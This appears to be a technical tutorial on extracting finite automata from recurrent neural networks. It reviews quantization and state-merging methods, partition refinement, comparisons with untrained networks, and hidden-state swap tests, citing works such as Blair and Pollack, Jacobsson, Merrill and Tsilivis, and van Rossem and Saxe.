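2. Join any two hidden states within a distance ε of each other. Each connected group becomes one state. Two members of a group may be further than ε apart if a chain of closer points links them.
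3. For each group and symbol, look at all the recorded transitions. If they have different outputs, ε is too large. If they have the same output but lead to different groups, merge those groups and check again.
4. If step 3 finds a contradiction, halve ε and start again from the recorded data. A merger of the halting state with any other state also counts as a contradiction.
5. Minimize the result, leaving transitions that never occurred in the sample undefined.

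(*Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) describes an earlier method with a similar distance limit, which merges automaton states only if their hidden states lie within a distance d.)

The finished graph reproduces every recorded run, but a small enough ε guarantees this. Once each distinct hidden state is in its own group, the transitions can't conflict, because the network is deterministic, and the graph is only a record of the sample. It is more informative to check whether the graph stops changing as more runs are added, so Papazov and colleagues fixed ε, rebuilt the graph while adding one run at a time, and noted when it last changed.

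| Task | Runs in sample | ε | States before and after minimization | Graph settled at run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 100 | 0.5 | 23, 22 | 4 |
| Binary multiplication | 100 | 0.125 | 70, 61 | 42 |
| Decimal addition | 250 | 0.5 | 52, 52 | 143 |
| Decimal multiplication | 2,000 | 0.25 | 195, 182 | 1,870 |
| Simulating Turing machines | 100 | 0.5 | 49, 44 | 23 |

They compared the complete graphs, including the start state and all labels, because graphs with the same numbers of states and transitions can still differ.

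These machines also show a limit to comparing minimal machines, which can differ in size yet act the same on every valid input. The hand-written controller that provided the training examples for binary addition has 11 states, and the extracted one has 22. A different extraction method, applied to another trained controller, gave one with 17. Papazov and colleagues proved that all three act identically on every valid addition problem. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra wrote the proofs, and the researchers checked them.

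The machines can differ in size because a controller reads only what is on the board, so many sequences of symbols never occur. A minimal DFA is unique only if every string counts as a possible input. Otherwise, a difference in size proves nothing by itself, and a separating string settles a disagreement only if the network could encounter it.

Restricting the inputs in this way can make the comparison impossible to complete. Papazov and colleagues proved that no algorithm can calculate, for every pair of such controllers, an input length up to which testing would guarantee that they always agree. If two controllers differ on any string at all, they still differ on one of length at most m + n − 2, but that string may be one that neither controller could ever read.

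### Why a plateau is evidence and not proof

The proofs about addition concern the extracted machine. Papazov and colleagues assume graph stability to extend them to the neural controller. Graph stability means that, for some ε above zero and some finite sample of runs, adding more valid runs changes nothing in the graph except possibly the names of its states. The added runs can be of any length and can include the beginnings of runs that never halt.

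From this assumption, they prove in Theorem 4.3 that the extracted machine gives the same outputs as the controller on every valid input. Adding the controller's run on any valid input to the sample gives a new graph that reproduces that run, because extraction never discards a transition. By assumption the new graph is the same as the old one, so the old graph already reproduced the run.

The argument depends almost entirely on the assumption, which already covers every run the controller could ever make. The assumption is useful because it states precisely what a plateau would have to establish, but a finite plateau can't establish it. In the Turing machine case, 77 runs followed the last change. If each new run had a 3 per cent chance of changing the graph, it would still stay unchanged for 77 runs about one time in ten.

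The plateau is also a weaker test than it appears. Papazov and colleagues chose ε using the whole sample, so the later runs had helped select a threshold at which they fit the graph. An analyst could avoid this by choosing ε on half of the runs and then adding the other half. For decimal multiplication, the graph was still changing at run 1,870 of 2,000, and the researchers had selected 1,645 of the inputs to cover particular cases. The plateau of 130 runs is therefore little evidence of whether typical new inputs would change the graph.

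Input length matters more. The sample for the Turing machine task used inputs of five symbols, and the samples for addition used numbers of at most ten digits. A hidden state that drifts slowly could stay within its group on all of these inputs but leave it on a longer one. Separate tests make this less likely, since one of the trained controllers for simulating Turing machines chose the correct action at every step on inputs of 500 symbols, in runs of up to 15 million steps. But those tests compared only the actions, and a hidden state can drift a long way before an action changes. A more direct check is to record the hidden states during these long runs, add them to the sample at the same ε, and see whether the graph changes.

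## Build the cells from what the network does next

The quantizations compared so far all divide the state space by position, which Kolen considered the wrong criterion. An analyst can instead group hidden states by the outputs that follow from them. In *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers*, Blair and Pollack (1997) do this by starting from the network's own boundary between accepting and rejecting hidden states.

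### Refining the accept/reject boundary

Their networks read strings of 0s and 1s. Let w0 be the recurrent map when the input is 0, and w1 the map when it is 1. Only the hidden states that the network can reach from its initial one matter. The first partition of these, S(1), has two cells, the accepting points and the rejecting points. Each later partition comes from the one before:

S(i+1) = S(i) ∨ w0⁻¹S(i) ∨ w1⁻¹S(i)

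The partition w0⁻¹S(i) groups points by the cell of S(i) they land in after a 0, and w1⁻¹S(i) does the same for a 1. The operator ∨ combines partitions, so two points stay in the same cell only if all three partitions group them together. A cell splits only when a 0 or a 1 sends its points to different cells.

S(1) separates two points if the network gives different answers at them, and S(2) also separates them if the answers differ after one more symbol. In general, two points share a cell of S(i) exactly when the network gives the same answers from both on every continuation of fewer than i symbols. The partitions therefore approach future-equivalence as i grows, and their definition doesn't use the distance between points.

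In the fading one-unit latch from the noise check (w = 0.5, with an output threshold of 0.2), S(1) cuts at 0.2. A blank takes x to tanh(0.5x), which is above 0.2 only if x is above 0.405, so S(2) adds a cut at 0.405. By the same calculation, S(3) adds one at 0.860. The next would be at 2.59, beyond the largest possible activation, so the refinement stops. Set and reset instructions add no cuts, because each sends every x into a single cell. The four cells are the four states this unit had before: just set, one blank later, two blanks later, and off. The cuts at 0.405 and 0.860 follow from the unit's weight and output threshold, not from a choice by the analyst.

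The same rule separates chaos that affects the output from chaos that doesn't. In the map x → 3.6x(1−x), with an output boundary at 0.7, the attractor has two intervals and every point in one moves to the other, so the refinement stops at two cells. In the doubling map with an output boundary at 1/2, every round cuts each cell in half, so the number of cells grows from 2 to 4 to 8 and so on without end. An analyst who refines the cells for a network like Kolen's sees the machine keep growing, a warning sign they would miss with a single fixed grid.

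### Why a deterministic machine is exact

From each partition S(i), Blair and Pollack build a machine M(i) with one state per cell. It has a transition labelled 0 from cell U to cell V if w0 takes at least one point of U into V, and likewise for 1. If a symbol sends points of one cell into different cells, that state has several transitions with the same label and the machine is nondeterministic. Their proposition is that if M(i) is deterministic for some i, the refinement stops there and M(i) gives the same answer as the network on every string.

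To see that refinement stops, suppose the next partition split some cell U. Then U would contain two points that the same symbol, say 0, sends to different cells V and W of S(i), so M(i) would have transitions labelled 0 from U to both V and W, which a deterministic machine can't have.

We can show that the machine is exact by following the network's hidden state as it reads any string. Each symbol takes the hidden state from one cell to the next, so M(i) has a transition between those cells labeled with that symbol. Since M(i) is deterministic, it has no other transition from the first cell with that label. The machine starts in the cell that contains the initial hidden state, so after each symbol it is in the cell that contains the network's current hidden state. Every cell lies wholly on one side of the accept/reject boundary, so the machine and the network give the same answer.

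Conversely, if the network's language has a minimal DFA with n states, the reachable points fall into n future-equivalence classes, and no S(i) can have more than n cells. Every round that changes the partition adds at least one cell, so refinement stops after at most n − 2 rounds and produces the minimal DFA. With exact arithmetic, the refinement ends if and only if the network's language is regular, and the analyst's preferences about cells do not affect the resulting machine.

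A partition can be exact without being robust to noise. For the fading latch with an output threshold of zero, refinement stops immediately at two cells, the same two cells that even slight noise can mix up.

### Seven networks with two units

Blair and Pollack tried the method on networks with two recurrent units and 17 adjustable parameters, including the initial hidden state. They trained one network on each of Tomita's seven original data sets, which contain only 15 to 24 strings each. Because the state space was a small square, they could search it in detail for the reachable points.

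A computer can't refine a continuum, so they laid a lattice of 200 × 200 points over the square and rounded every new hidden state to the nearest point. They then repeated the calculation with 500 × 500 points. The refinement always ends on a lattice, because there are only finitely many points to separate, so the evidence comes from comparing the two resolutions. The network is probably regular if both lattices give machines of the same size, and probably not if the finer lattice gives a far larger one.

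| Network | Training epochs | States at 200 × 200 | States at 500 × 500 | Smallest DFA for Tomita's data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N1 | 200 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| N2 | 600 | 341 | 881 | 3 |
| N3 | 400 | 272 | 808 | 5 |
| N4 | 200 | 2,052 | 7,248 | 4 |
| N4 | 400 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| N5 | 800 | 21 | 7 | 4 |
| N6 | 200 | 7,123 | 39,200 | 3 |
| N6 | 600 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| N7 | 600 | 264 | 806 | 5 |

At the first epoch count shown, every network had already learned its training strings, yet five of the seven appeared to be non-regular. N4 and N6 became regular with more training, but N2, N3 and N7 had not after 10,000 epochs. Blair and Pollack suggest that a small network can fit sparse data more easily with a non-regular language than with the small regular one a person would expect. An analyst who extracted a three-state machine from N2 with a coarse grid would have described Tomita's data rather than the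 network.

Even an unfinished refinement gives some reliable information. The second machine for N2 shows that the network rejects every string ending in 1. The third shows that it accepts any number of repetitions of 10 and rejects every string ending in 110.

N4 learned the language of strings without 000, used in the first worked example with states A to D. After 371 epochs it classified its training strings correctly, but refinement on the finer lattice produced machines of up to 2,564 states. One epoch later, refinement ended after three steps with the correct four-state machine. Between the two epochs, the network's 17 parameters had moved a straight-line distance of only 0.004.

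The steps for the later network separate D first, then C, then B, which leaves A. This is the same order as in the minimization of that first example.

We can trace these states using the printed weights. On a long run of 1s, the hidden state settles near (0.98, −0.98), which lies in A. Three 0s then move it in turn to about (0.35, −1.00), (−0.64, −0.92) and (−0.99, 0.78), which lie in B, C and D.

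A clustering method could have found those four groups too. N5 is a harder test because its reachable points are scattered over the square with no visible clusters. Refinement still found a seven-state machine on the finer lattice. Since refinement never separates future-equivalent points, the three states beyond Tomita's four can't be redundant. The seven-state machine must accept a language that differs from Tomita's but agrees with it on the training strings.

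### What the lattice contributes

The proposition is about exact partitions, but the table describes networks with rounded hidden states. Blair and Pollack acknowledge that the calculations are strong evidence, not proof. They also note that on a lattice their procedure amounts to ordinary minimization, which Giles and colleagues had already applied to much coarser grids.

Rounding acts as noise. Neighbouring points on the coarser lattice are about 0.01 apart, so rounding moves each activation by at most about 0.005. If N5's states were robust to noise of that size, both lattices would have given the same machine. They gave 21 states and 7, so any states N5 has are not that robust. Without a third, finer lattice, we also can't be sure that 7 is the final number.

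The later of N4's two networks doesn't quite implement the four-state machine when we run it without a lattice, using the weights as printed to three decimals. After a long run of 1s and then 000, it should reject every continuation. But if the continuation is 10 repeated, the hidden state drifts slowly back towards the accepting side, and the network accepts after roughly 40 repetitions.

At its slowest, the state creeps about 0.003 per repetition. Points on the finer lattice are 0.004 apart, so rounding to the lattice can hold the state in place and hide the creep. With the weights from one epoch earlier, the slowest creep is about 0.005, which rounding is much less likely to stop. The lattice may therefore explain why the number of states collapsed between exactly those two epochs. The printed weights are rounded to the third decimal, which seems too small a change to have caused the creep.

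The transition is probably real, since one more epoch of change at the same rate would nearly have ended the creep, and the two lattices agree at 400 epochs. But the four-state machine extracted at the transition seems to describe behavior the network had not quite reached. An analyst can check for this by running the unrounded network on long repetitions of short strings, which give slow drift time to accumulate.

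The method also scales badly. Blair and Pollack do not claim it is efficient in more dimensions, and a lattice with 500 points per unit would have about 4 × 10²¹ points for eight units. Later methods keep the rule for splitting cells but apply it to hidden states recorded from actual runs.

### Splitting cells on recorded runs

Jacobsson developed the most complete of these methods, the Crystallizing Substochastic Sequential Machine Extractor (CrySSMEx). It starts from recorded runs of the network, where each entry lists a hidden state, the input symbol, the output and the next hidden state.

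1. Put all the recorded hidden states into one cell.
2. Build a machine whose transitions have probabilities, estimated from how often the recorded moves occur.
3. Find each cell that does not determine its output or its next cell. For that cell, choose the input symbol after which the output is most uncertain, or the next cell if the output is already certain.
4. Label the hidden states that received this symbol by what followed, and split the cell so as to separate the labels.
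5. Merge cells that the machine gives no reason to distinguish.
6. Repeat from step 2 until every transition is certain.

A cell can consist of several disconnected pieces, because merging ignores position. But distance still determines the shape of the pieces, because the method separates the labels by assigning each hidden state to the nearest of several average vectors. Hidden states that were not in the record are assigned the same way.

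Jacobsson tested the method on 100 networks with two recurrent units, which had learned to predict symbols in strings of n a's followed by n b's, for n from 1 to 10. It always produced an eleven-state machine that matched the network on the recorded strings. A regular grid typically needed at least 40 × 40 cells to do the same, and then gave 25 to 70 states. Any sufficiently fine partition can reproduce a record, so the machines' small size is better evidence that they are not artifacts of the partition than their match with the recorded strings. Ninety of the machines were of one type and ten were of another. Jacobsson suspected that the networks' dynamics caused the difference but did not settle the question.

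The method also worked on a network of 1,000 recurrent units with small random weights, extracting a 19-state machine in six rounds. The large state space was no obstacle because small weights make the effect of old inputs fade quickly. With larger random weights, the extracted machines sometimes seemed to grow without limit.

Chaotic maps gave the result one would expect from the doubling map. Jacobsson recorded only whether x rose, fell or stayed the same in the map x → ax(1−x). For six values of a between 3.7 and 4, both the number of states and the number needed per correctly predicted symbol grew exponentially with each round. At a = 3.85, however, three states predicted the output indefinitely. The map there visits three separate intervals in turn, so any irregular movement within an interval does not affect the output.

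CrySSMEx has no proof of correctness, and it can fail to finish even on a simple task. When the record contained only ten copies of each string length instead of 200, splits and merges sometimes cancelled each other and the method looped. Skipping the merges ended the loop but left more than eleven states.

The merging step also requires a choice that the data don't determine. If a state's transition on some symbol was never recorded, that state may be compatible with two others that are incompatible with each other. Jacobsson's original rule merges states only if they are compatible with exactly the same set of states. Jacobsson, Frank and Federici, in *Automated Abstraction of Dynamic Neural Systems for Natural Language Processing*, merged all states linked by compatibility, directly or through other states, even if some were incompatible with each other. They warn that a single state with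 no recorded transitions could then collapse the whole machine into one state.

Weiss and colleagues avoid this problem by querying the network on any string they need. As in CrySSMEx, they begin with a single cell. They check every counterexample against the network, so each state of the final L* machine corresponds to a real difference in how the network classifies strings. The machine can't have more states than the minimal DFA of the network's language, but it can have fewer. In one experiment, the comparison ended too early and accepted a two-state automaton that matched the network poorly. The first split divides the state space along up to ten dimensions at once, creating up to 1,024 cells, to make such cases rarer.

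### How Jacobsson answered Kolen

Jacobsson accepted Kolen's criticism, since quantization is a crucial part of almost all extraction methods, but saw several reasons to continue. Extraction can avoid quantization altogether, as Vahed and Omlin's method does by ignoring the hidden states. Casey's theorem guarantees that extraction can succeed if the network robustly implements an automaton. Blair and Pollack's growing machines suggest that failure can also be informative, because it may indicate that the network implements no automaton. An analyst who refines the cells can therefore learn something from either outcome, whereas Kolen considered fixed cells.

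Jacobsson also passed on a remark by Peter Tiňo that in Kolen's argument the observer divides time as well as state space. The observer of the spinning wheel does choose how often to sample it. But a recurrent network already moves in steps, one for each input symbol, so its observer doesn't have that choice.

Jacobsson mainly proposed focusing less on the language class and more on how closely the extracted machine approximates the network, since any real application involves a finite set of inputs, for which some finite machine always exists. This is reasonable for someone who wants to predict a network on strings of ordinary length, but it doesn't show that the machine's states belong to the network. Jacobsson also conceded that when a machine makes errors, no one yet knew how to tell whether the quantization was poor or the network was not a finite automaton at all. Refining the cells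 helps with this, because it removes errors caused by poor quantization but only postpones those that arise because the network is not a finite automaton.

### Starting from too many states

Extraction can also work in the opposite direction, by starting with many states and merging them. Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, start with a prefix tree, which has a separate state for every string and every beginning of a string in a sample. They use the network to label each state as accepting or rejecting, then merge two states if their labels agree and the cosine of the angle between their hidden states is above 1 − κ, where κ is a small tolerance. Finally, they minimize the result.

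With 300 sample strings and κ = 0.01, the method found the correct DFA for the first six Tomita languages in all five trials, and for the seventh in three of the five. The networks had 100 recurrent units and classified their test strings perfectly, so in these experiments the correct DFA was also faithful to the network.

Part of Kolen's objection still applies, because the extracted machine depends on the tolerance κ. For the language of repeated ab, setting κ = 0.5 merged too many states and left a machine that accepted only the empty string. With κ = 0.01, the merged machine was correct but had many redundant states, which minimization then removed. The labels do little to prevent a bad merge, because they indicate only whether the two states accept now, not what happens after further input. The result can also depend on the order of the merges, since a merged state keeps the hidden state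 of only one of its members.

For one kind of network, however, the network itself indicates a suitable tolerance. If training pushes every activation close to −1 or 1, the hidden states lie near the corners of a cube. Merrill and Tsilivis prove that two hidden states then belong to the same corner if their cosine is at least 1 − κ and

√κ < √2 (1/√d − ε)

Here d is the number of units, and ε is the largest distance between a hidden state and its corner after both are scaled to length 1. With 100 units and κ = 0.01, the condition holds if ε is below about 0.029. An analyst can measure ε, so the choice of κ need not be arbitrary. Merrill and Tsilivis did not choose κ this way in their experiments, where a small κ followed by minimization was enough.

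They also found that extraction became easier when training continued after a network reached perfect accuracy. For the first six languages, the number of states before minimization tended to fall with further training, though it sometimes rose suddenly. This agrees with the merging of hidden states that van Rossem and Saxe observed, and suggests that the extra states in an early extraction may come from the network as well as from the tolerance.

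*Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* extends state merging to networks that take real numbers as input instead of symbols. The analyst first divides the inputs into classes, such as negative numbers and numbers from 0 to 10, which serve as the alphabet. As in the splitting rule, if two recorded runs pass through the same sequence of classes but the network gives different answers, the classes are too coarse and the analyst tries finer ones. The analyst still merges hidden states whenever the distance between them, measured by angle, is within a chosen limit d.

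On real-number versions of the seven Tomita languages, the extracted automata had as many states as the originals and agreed with the networks on every test string. But the languages were defined by whether each number was negative, so the test did not show whether the method can find suitable classes when nobody knows them beforehand.

### What the analyst still chooses

Building cells from the network's behaviour limits where the observer can draw them, but the observer still has several decisions to make. Reports of extracted automata should state these decisions, because a different decision may give a different automaton.

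- The alphabet is fixed by the task when a network reads symbols, but not when it reads measurements or other real numbers.
- The output threshold determines the first partition, and every later split follows from it. Jacobsson and colleagues extracted machines from a network that predicted the next word, and counted only the type of word it rated highest. Where several types were grammatical, the machine needed many extra states to reproduce which one the network happened to prefer, and after 38 rounds it was too large to read easily.
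- The strings tried determine which differences can appear at all. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* adds artificial strings to the training data because many transitions would otherwise never occur in the record.
- The tolerance may be the spacing of a lattice, an angle between hidden states, or a minimum number of observations. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* splits a cell only if the conflicting transitions each occur more than a set number of times, and it tunes that number for accuracy on the task. Rare behaviour of the network may then disappear from the machine.
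- The stopping rule matters whenever refinement has not ended by itself. Weiss and colleagues stopped their extraction from the email network after 400 seconds. The last automaton it had proposed had 134 states, and its accuracy on the training strings was close to chance.

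## Compare the trained network with an untrained one

An extracted machine can pass all the earlier checks even if training did not produce it. In most networks, each input symbol draws hidden states closer together even before training. The states can then form separate groups, and these groups can survive noise and give the same machine on many grids. That machine describes the network, but it is no evidence that the network learned the task's states through training. To test that, the analyst has to repeat the extraction on an untrained copy of the network.

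### Clusters in a network that has learned nothing

Cleeremans and colleagues attributed the clusters that matched the nodes of their grammar to training. Kolen (1994) disagreed in *The Origin of Clusters in Recurrent Neural Network State Space*. Kolen built an untrained network with two recurrent units and random weights drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. When the network was given every string of up to eight letters from the same grammar, its hidden states formed clear clusters, and strings with the same last two letters landed close together.

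In this grammar the last two letters determine the current node, so each clump belongs to a single node even before training. The output layer only has to label the clumps correctly, and Kolen noted that some output function can always do this. On this view, training mostly changes how the output layer labels the clumps. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues had printed a cluster diagram of their own untrained network in 1988, and it was also grouped by the most recent letter.

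Kolen's cluster diagram also shows that the random network doesn't group strings by which letters may follow them. Strings that lead to node 2 of the grammar can end in T, P or X, and they appear in three separate places in the diagram, although the same letters may follow them all. Strings ending in PV appear side by side, although they are listed under two different nodes. (In the standard grammar PV always leads to the same node, so the simulated version seems to have had an arrow reversed.) The trained network of Cleeremans and colleagues did group hidden states by the predictions they called for. Recency explains why clusters exist at all, but not why the trained network grouped its states by prediction.

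### Why the latest symbols decide the cluster

Suppose that the recurrent map f_s for every symbol s is a contraction, which means that for some factor c below 1 and any two hidden states h and h′,

‖f_s(h) − f_s(h′)‖ ≤ c ‖h − h′‖

Two different strings can leave the network anywhere in its state space, but never further apart than the diameter D of that space. If both strings then continue with the same k symbols, each symbol multiplies the distance by at most c, so the final distance is at most

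c^k · D

With c = 0.5 and k = 5, the two hidden states are at most 1/32 of the diameter D apart, whatever came before the last five symbols. For two units with activations between 0 and 1, D is √2, so the distance is at most 0.044. A grid with q = 10 has cells 0.1 wide, so it will usually put both hidden states in the same cell.

Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková derive this bound in *Markovian Architectural Bias of Recurrent Neural Networks* and note that it applies to networks with the usual small initial weights. The slope of the logistic function never exceeds 1/4, so c is at most a quarter of the largest factor by which the recurrent weights stretch any vector. When weights are drawn the way Kolen drew his, that factor exceeds 4 in fewer than one in 300 networks. For 16 units with weights between −0.5 and 0.5, as in the experiments of Tiňo and colleagues, it is typically about 2.3, so c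 is typically below 0.6. *Architectural Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* calls this tendency "architectural bias", a term taken from Christiansen and Chater, who in 1999 compared networks before and after training.

### The machine that a quantizer finds

The effect is exact in a simple model that Tiňo, Hammer and Bodén, in *Markovian bias of neural-based architectures with feedback connections*, call a fractal prediction machine. For an alphabet of 0 and 1 and a contraction factor of 0.5, it needs one unit:

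h′ = 0.5h + 0.5x

where x is the new symbol. Each step moves the binary digits of h one place to the right and writes the new symbol in front, which is the doubling map run backwards. Starting from 0, the string 01101 gives 0.10110 in binary, or 0.6875.

If an analyst divides the interval from 0 to 1 into 32 equal cells, each cell holds exactly the hidden states reached by strings with the same last five symbols. Shorter strings behave as if 0s came before them. The extracted machine has 32 states, and every transition is correct because the next cell depends only on the last four symbols and the new one. With four cells the machine would track the last two symbols, and with 1,024 the last ten. Minimization then merges whichever of these states the output labels allow.

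Hammer and Tiño (2003), in *Recurrent Neural Networks with Small Weights Implement Definite Memory Machines*, proved a general version. A machine that remembers only a fixed number of recent symbols can approximate any contracting network as closely as desired, on strings of any length, and some contracting network can simulate any such machine. Tiňo and colleagues give the memory needed as

L = ln(κD/ε) / ln(1/c)

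where ε is the permitted error in the output and κ is the steepest slope of the output map. With c = 0.5, κ = 1, ε = 0.1 and 16 units, for which D = 4, six symbols are enough. The theorem concerns output values and not accept or reject labels, which can depend on arbitrarily small differences near the threshold, as they do in the fading latch.

With suitable labels, such a machine recognizes any definite language, where only a fixed number of final symbols matter. It also predicts the next letter of Kolen's grammar. According to Tiňo and colleagues, a random network with a trained output layer can perform any task of this kind if it has enough units. A memory of five binary symbols must distinguish 32 cases, and a linear output layer is almost surely enough if the network has at least 32 units.

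Parity, the even-or-odd task, by contrast, can't be computed from the last k symbols for any fixed k, because a run of k 1s and a run of k+1 1s share their last k symbols but need opposite answers. In the one-unit model, 11111 and 111111 both land in the top cell of the 32. *Parity Requires Unified Input Dependence and Negative Eigenvalues in SSMs* (2025) describes a similar proof for linear recurrent models. If no eigenvalue of the recurrent matrices is negative or complex, the hidden state converges on a long run of 1s and no longer records whether the count is odd or even. *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* (2026) sets out the smallest linear solution, a single hidden value of 1 or −1 that changes sign at every 1, so its two states never converge.

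Parity is a good task for detecting learned states if the test strings are long enough. A machine that remembers only ten symbols can correctly label every string of up to ten symbols, but it does no better than chance on long random strings.

### Credit to learning only what the untrained network lacks

Tiňo and colleagues proposed using models extracted before training as the baseline for models extracted afterwards. They ran a network on a training sequence, grouped its hidden states by k-means, and counted which symbols followed each group. These counts replaced the output layer, while the network's recurrent map still produced the hidden states. They did this with trained and untrained networks of 16 units, using up to 300 groups, and averaged the results over ten runs.

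One data set recorded the rises and falls in a chaotic laser's activity, using four symbols. The other came from a context-free language in which every 1 needs a matching 3 and every 2 a matching 4, nested like brackets. The score is the average surprise per symbol, scaled so that perfect prediction scores 0 and uniform guessing scores 1. The comparison also included Markov models that vary how many past symbols they use.

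| Data | Markov model | Groups from untrained network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Nested language | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.52 |

On the laser data, the trained network beats uniform guessing by 0.86, and the untrained recurrent map beats it by 0.83. Someone who saw only the trained network's clusters and its good score would have credited training with almost all of the improvement. On the nested language, the untrained map accounts for two thirds of the improvement, and training closed about four fifths of the remaining gap to the best possible score, 0.477. The baseline's counts come from the training data, but its hidden states involve no learning.

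The same control works for an extracted automaton:

1. Take the network at its initial weights, along with several other random initializations.
2. Feed each one the strings used for the trained network and divide its state space with the same settings. Scale any distance threshold to the spread of the hidden states, because small weights confine them to a small region.
3. Label each cell by the trained network's most common answer on the strings that reach it. The untrained output layer would give arbitrary labels and make the baseline look worse than it is.
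4. Compare the machines before minimization, and measure how well each predicts the trained network on strings much longer than those in training.

The networks have to be compared before minimization, because minimization can hide what training did. In Kolen's random network, correct labels would let minimization merge the three separate groups for node 2, and the result could be the same small machine that a trained network gives. The difference is in the hidden states, and two kinds of string pair reveal it: pairs that end alike but belong in different automaton states, and pairs that end differently but belong in the same one. Contraction alone puts the first kind close together and leaves the second kind apart. Training is responsible where the trained network separates the first kind and brings the second kind together.

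The choice of random network also matters. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) studied sparse autoencoders, which describe a model's activations using a few features from a large set. In many settings, automatically written explanations of these features scored about as well for randomized language models as for trained ones. Weights redrawn at the scale of the trained weights gave results closer to the trained model's than its initial weights did. In a recurrent network, the two choices test different things. With its initial weights, the network usually contracts, bringing different states closer together, but with random weights as large as the trained ones it may not.

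Such a control sometimes shows a difference in the trained model's favor. Heap and colleagues found that features responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers of the trained models, but not in those of the randomized models. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) applied a different search for features to three language models and to randomly initialized copies. Of 175 features, the search recovered none in two of the random copies and 11 in the third.

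### A parity network that grows a tree and then merges it

Van Rossem and Saxe's network is the clearest case of training creating states. It has 100 ReLU units and learned parity from all strings of up to ten symbols. The researchers extracted an automaton after every epoch, so they could watch the states form.

They start with one state per training string and treat two strings as reaching the same state if their hidden states are less than ε apart, where ε is 0.01 times the standard deviation of the hidden states. A transition leads to whichever state the recurrent map reaches on the next symbol. Identical hidden states stay identical when given the same further input, but later steps could separate hidden states that are only within ε of each other. As with the distance rule of Papazov and colleagues, a chain of close pairs can also link hidden states that are further than ε apart. Neither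 problem matters if the hidden states in each group are very close together, and tests on long strings can check for drift.

Before training, the automaton had few states and random outputs, as contraction predicts, because initial weights of the size used would shrink distances to about a fifth or less at each symbol. The automaton then expanded into the complete tree described earlier. Around the time the training error reached zero, states began to merge. Once enough had merged for every transition to lead to an existing state, the error fell on strings of all lengths at the same time, including strings of 10,000 symbols. The final automaton still had many redundant states, and minimization reduced it to two states.

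Contraction can't explain these mergers. If the network had merged strings because their last few symbols matched, about half of the merged pairs would have had opposite parity, but none of the 103,460 did. Only about a tenth of the roughly one million pairs of training strings with the same parity merged, which is why so many redundant states remained. The mergers also can't be explained by all the hidden states moving closer together, because the average distance between hidden states never fell during training.

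### When two states merge

Van Rossem and Saxe explain the mergers by continuity. Suppose two hidden states are close together and need the same outputs, but only the first gives the right output so far. Moving the second state towards the first also moves the second's output towards the right answer, so gradient descent can reduce the error by pulling the two states together.

Their model follows one such pair. Let d₀ be the initial distance between the two hidden states and N the number of continuations that follow both strings in the training data. The model treats the hidden states as freely adjustable vectors and approximates the outputs as linear near them. Training then ends at a distance d given by

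d² = A/2 + √(A²/4 + B²)

A = d₀² − rN · (mean squared difference between the initial outputs) / d₀²

B² = rN · (mean squared difference between the target outputs)

where r is the ratio of the speed at which hidden states learn to the speed at which the output map learns. The means run over the N continuations. The distance ends at zero only if B = 0 and A is negative. B = 0 means that the two strings have the same targets after every shared continuation, which is future-equivalence restricted to the training data.

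Whether A is negative depends on the amount of data. Suppose a pair has the same targets, r = 1, d₀² = 0.04 and a mean squared output difference of 0.0001. With N = 10, A is 0.04 − 0.025 = 0.015, so the two states stay apart. With N = 100, A is 0.04 − 0.25 = −0.21, so they merge.

The initial weights enter through G, the average factor by which the untrained recurrent map shrinks distances at each step. For a pair with the same targets, the condition becomes roughly

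C < N · G^(n−m)

where C is an unknown constant that depends on the architecture, m is the length of the shorter string, and n is the length of the shortest continuation, which is 0 here. Since G is below 1, longer strings merge more easily, and so do strings in networks with smaller initial weights. At m = 5, reducing G from 0.5 to 0.25 makes the right-hand side 32 times larger. The contraction that produces misleading clusters before training also helps training produce real states.

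Van Rossem and Saxe found the predicted boundary when they varied the size of the training set and the scale of the initial weights. Every network fitted its training strings, but those with too little data or initial weights that were too large kept a tree and stayed at chance, 50 per cent, on strings of 100 symbols. With enough data and small enough initial weights, accuracy jumped to 100 per cent. An analyst therefore can't tell from a perfect training score which kind of network they have. The machine extracted from Blair and Pollack's N4 shrank from thousands of states to four within one epoch, so it is worth extracting machines from several saved stages of training.

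The pair model also suggests why the tree comes first. The hidden states for longer strings tend to move faster during training, because the network applies the recurrent map more times to produce them. Two states with the same future can therefore move apart before they come together. As this predicts, pairs with very different string lengths moved apart first more often than pairs with similar lengths.

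### How far the result extends

The same pattern appeared on tasks that van Rossem and Saxe generated from random automata with one to seven states, and in a network with hyperbolic tangent units. Merrill and Tsilivis suggest another reason why longer training makes automata easier to extract: growing weights push the activations towards their extreme values. Both explanations may apply.

The pair model leaves out interactions among more than two states, as well as noise, regularization and the details of the architecture. Its authors also caution that an automaton may not fully describe a network that handles more complex or continuous data.

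Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, fit the account less well. They have no recurrent map from one hidden state to the next, so merging two hidden states doesn't create a transition back to an earlier state. Van Rossem and Saxe trained a one-layer transformer on subtraction modulo 96 and found no clear merging in its hidden activations, but the number of distinct attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on the others, rose and then fell.

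That result depends heavily on the threshold. Two attention patterns counted as the same state if the distance between them was less than 1.25 times the largest distance at the start of training. A much larger threshold gave one state at every epoch, and a much smaller one gave every possible state. Tests on long strings and the agreement of the merged pairs support the parity network's states, but the transformer's attention patterns have no comparable support.

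## Swap hidden states to test whether the automaton's states do any work

Training may create groups of hidden states that match an automaton's states, yet the network may compute its answers from something else. The tree inside van Rossem and Saxe's parity network showed that matching outputs can't rule this out, so the analyst has to change the hidden state partway through a string and observe the later outputs.

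### Swapping whole hidden states

1. Choose two strings u and v that land in the same cell, preferably with different endings and with hidden states far apart in the cell.
2. Run the network on u, overwrite its hidden state with the one it reaches on v, and feed it a continuation w. An LSTM carries two vectors from step to step, so the analyst must overwrite both.
3. Compare the output with the one the network gives on uw without the swap. Repeat for many continuations, including all the short ones, and count the agreements. If the cell is a state, every continuation should agree.
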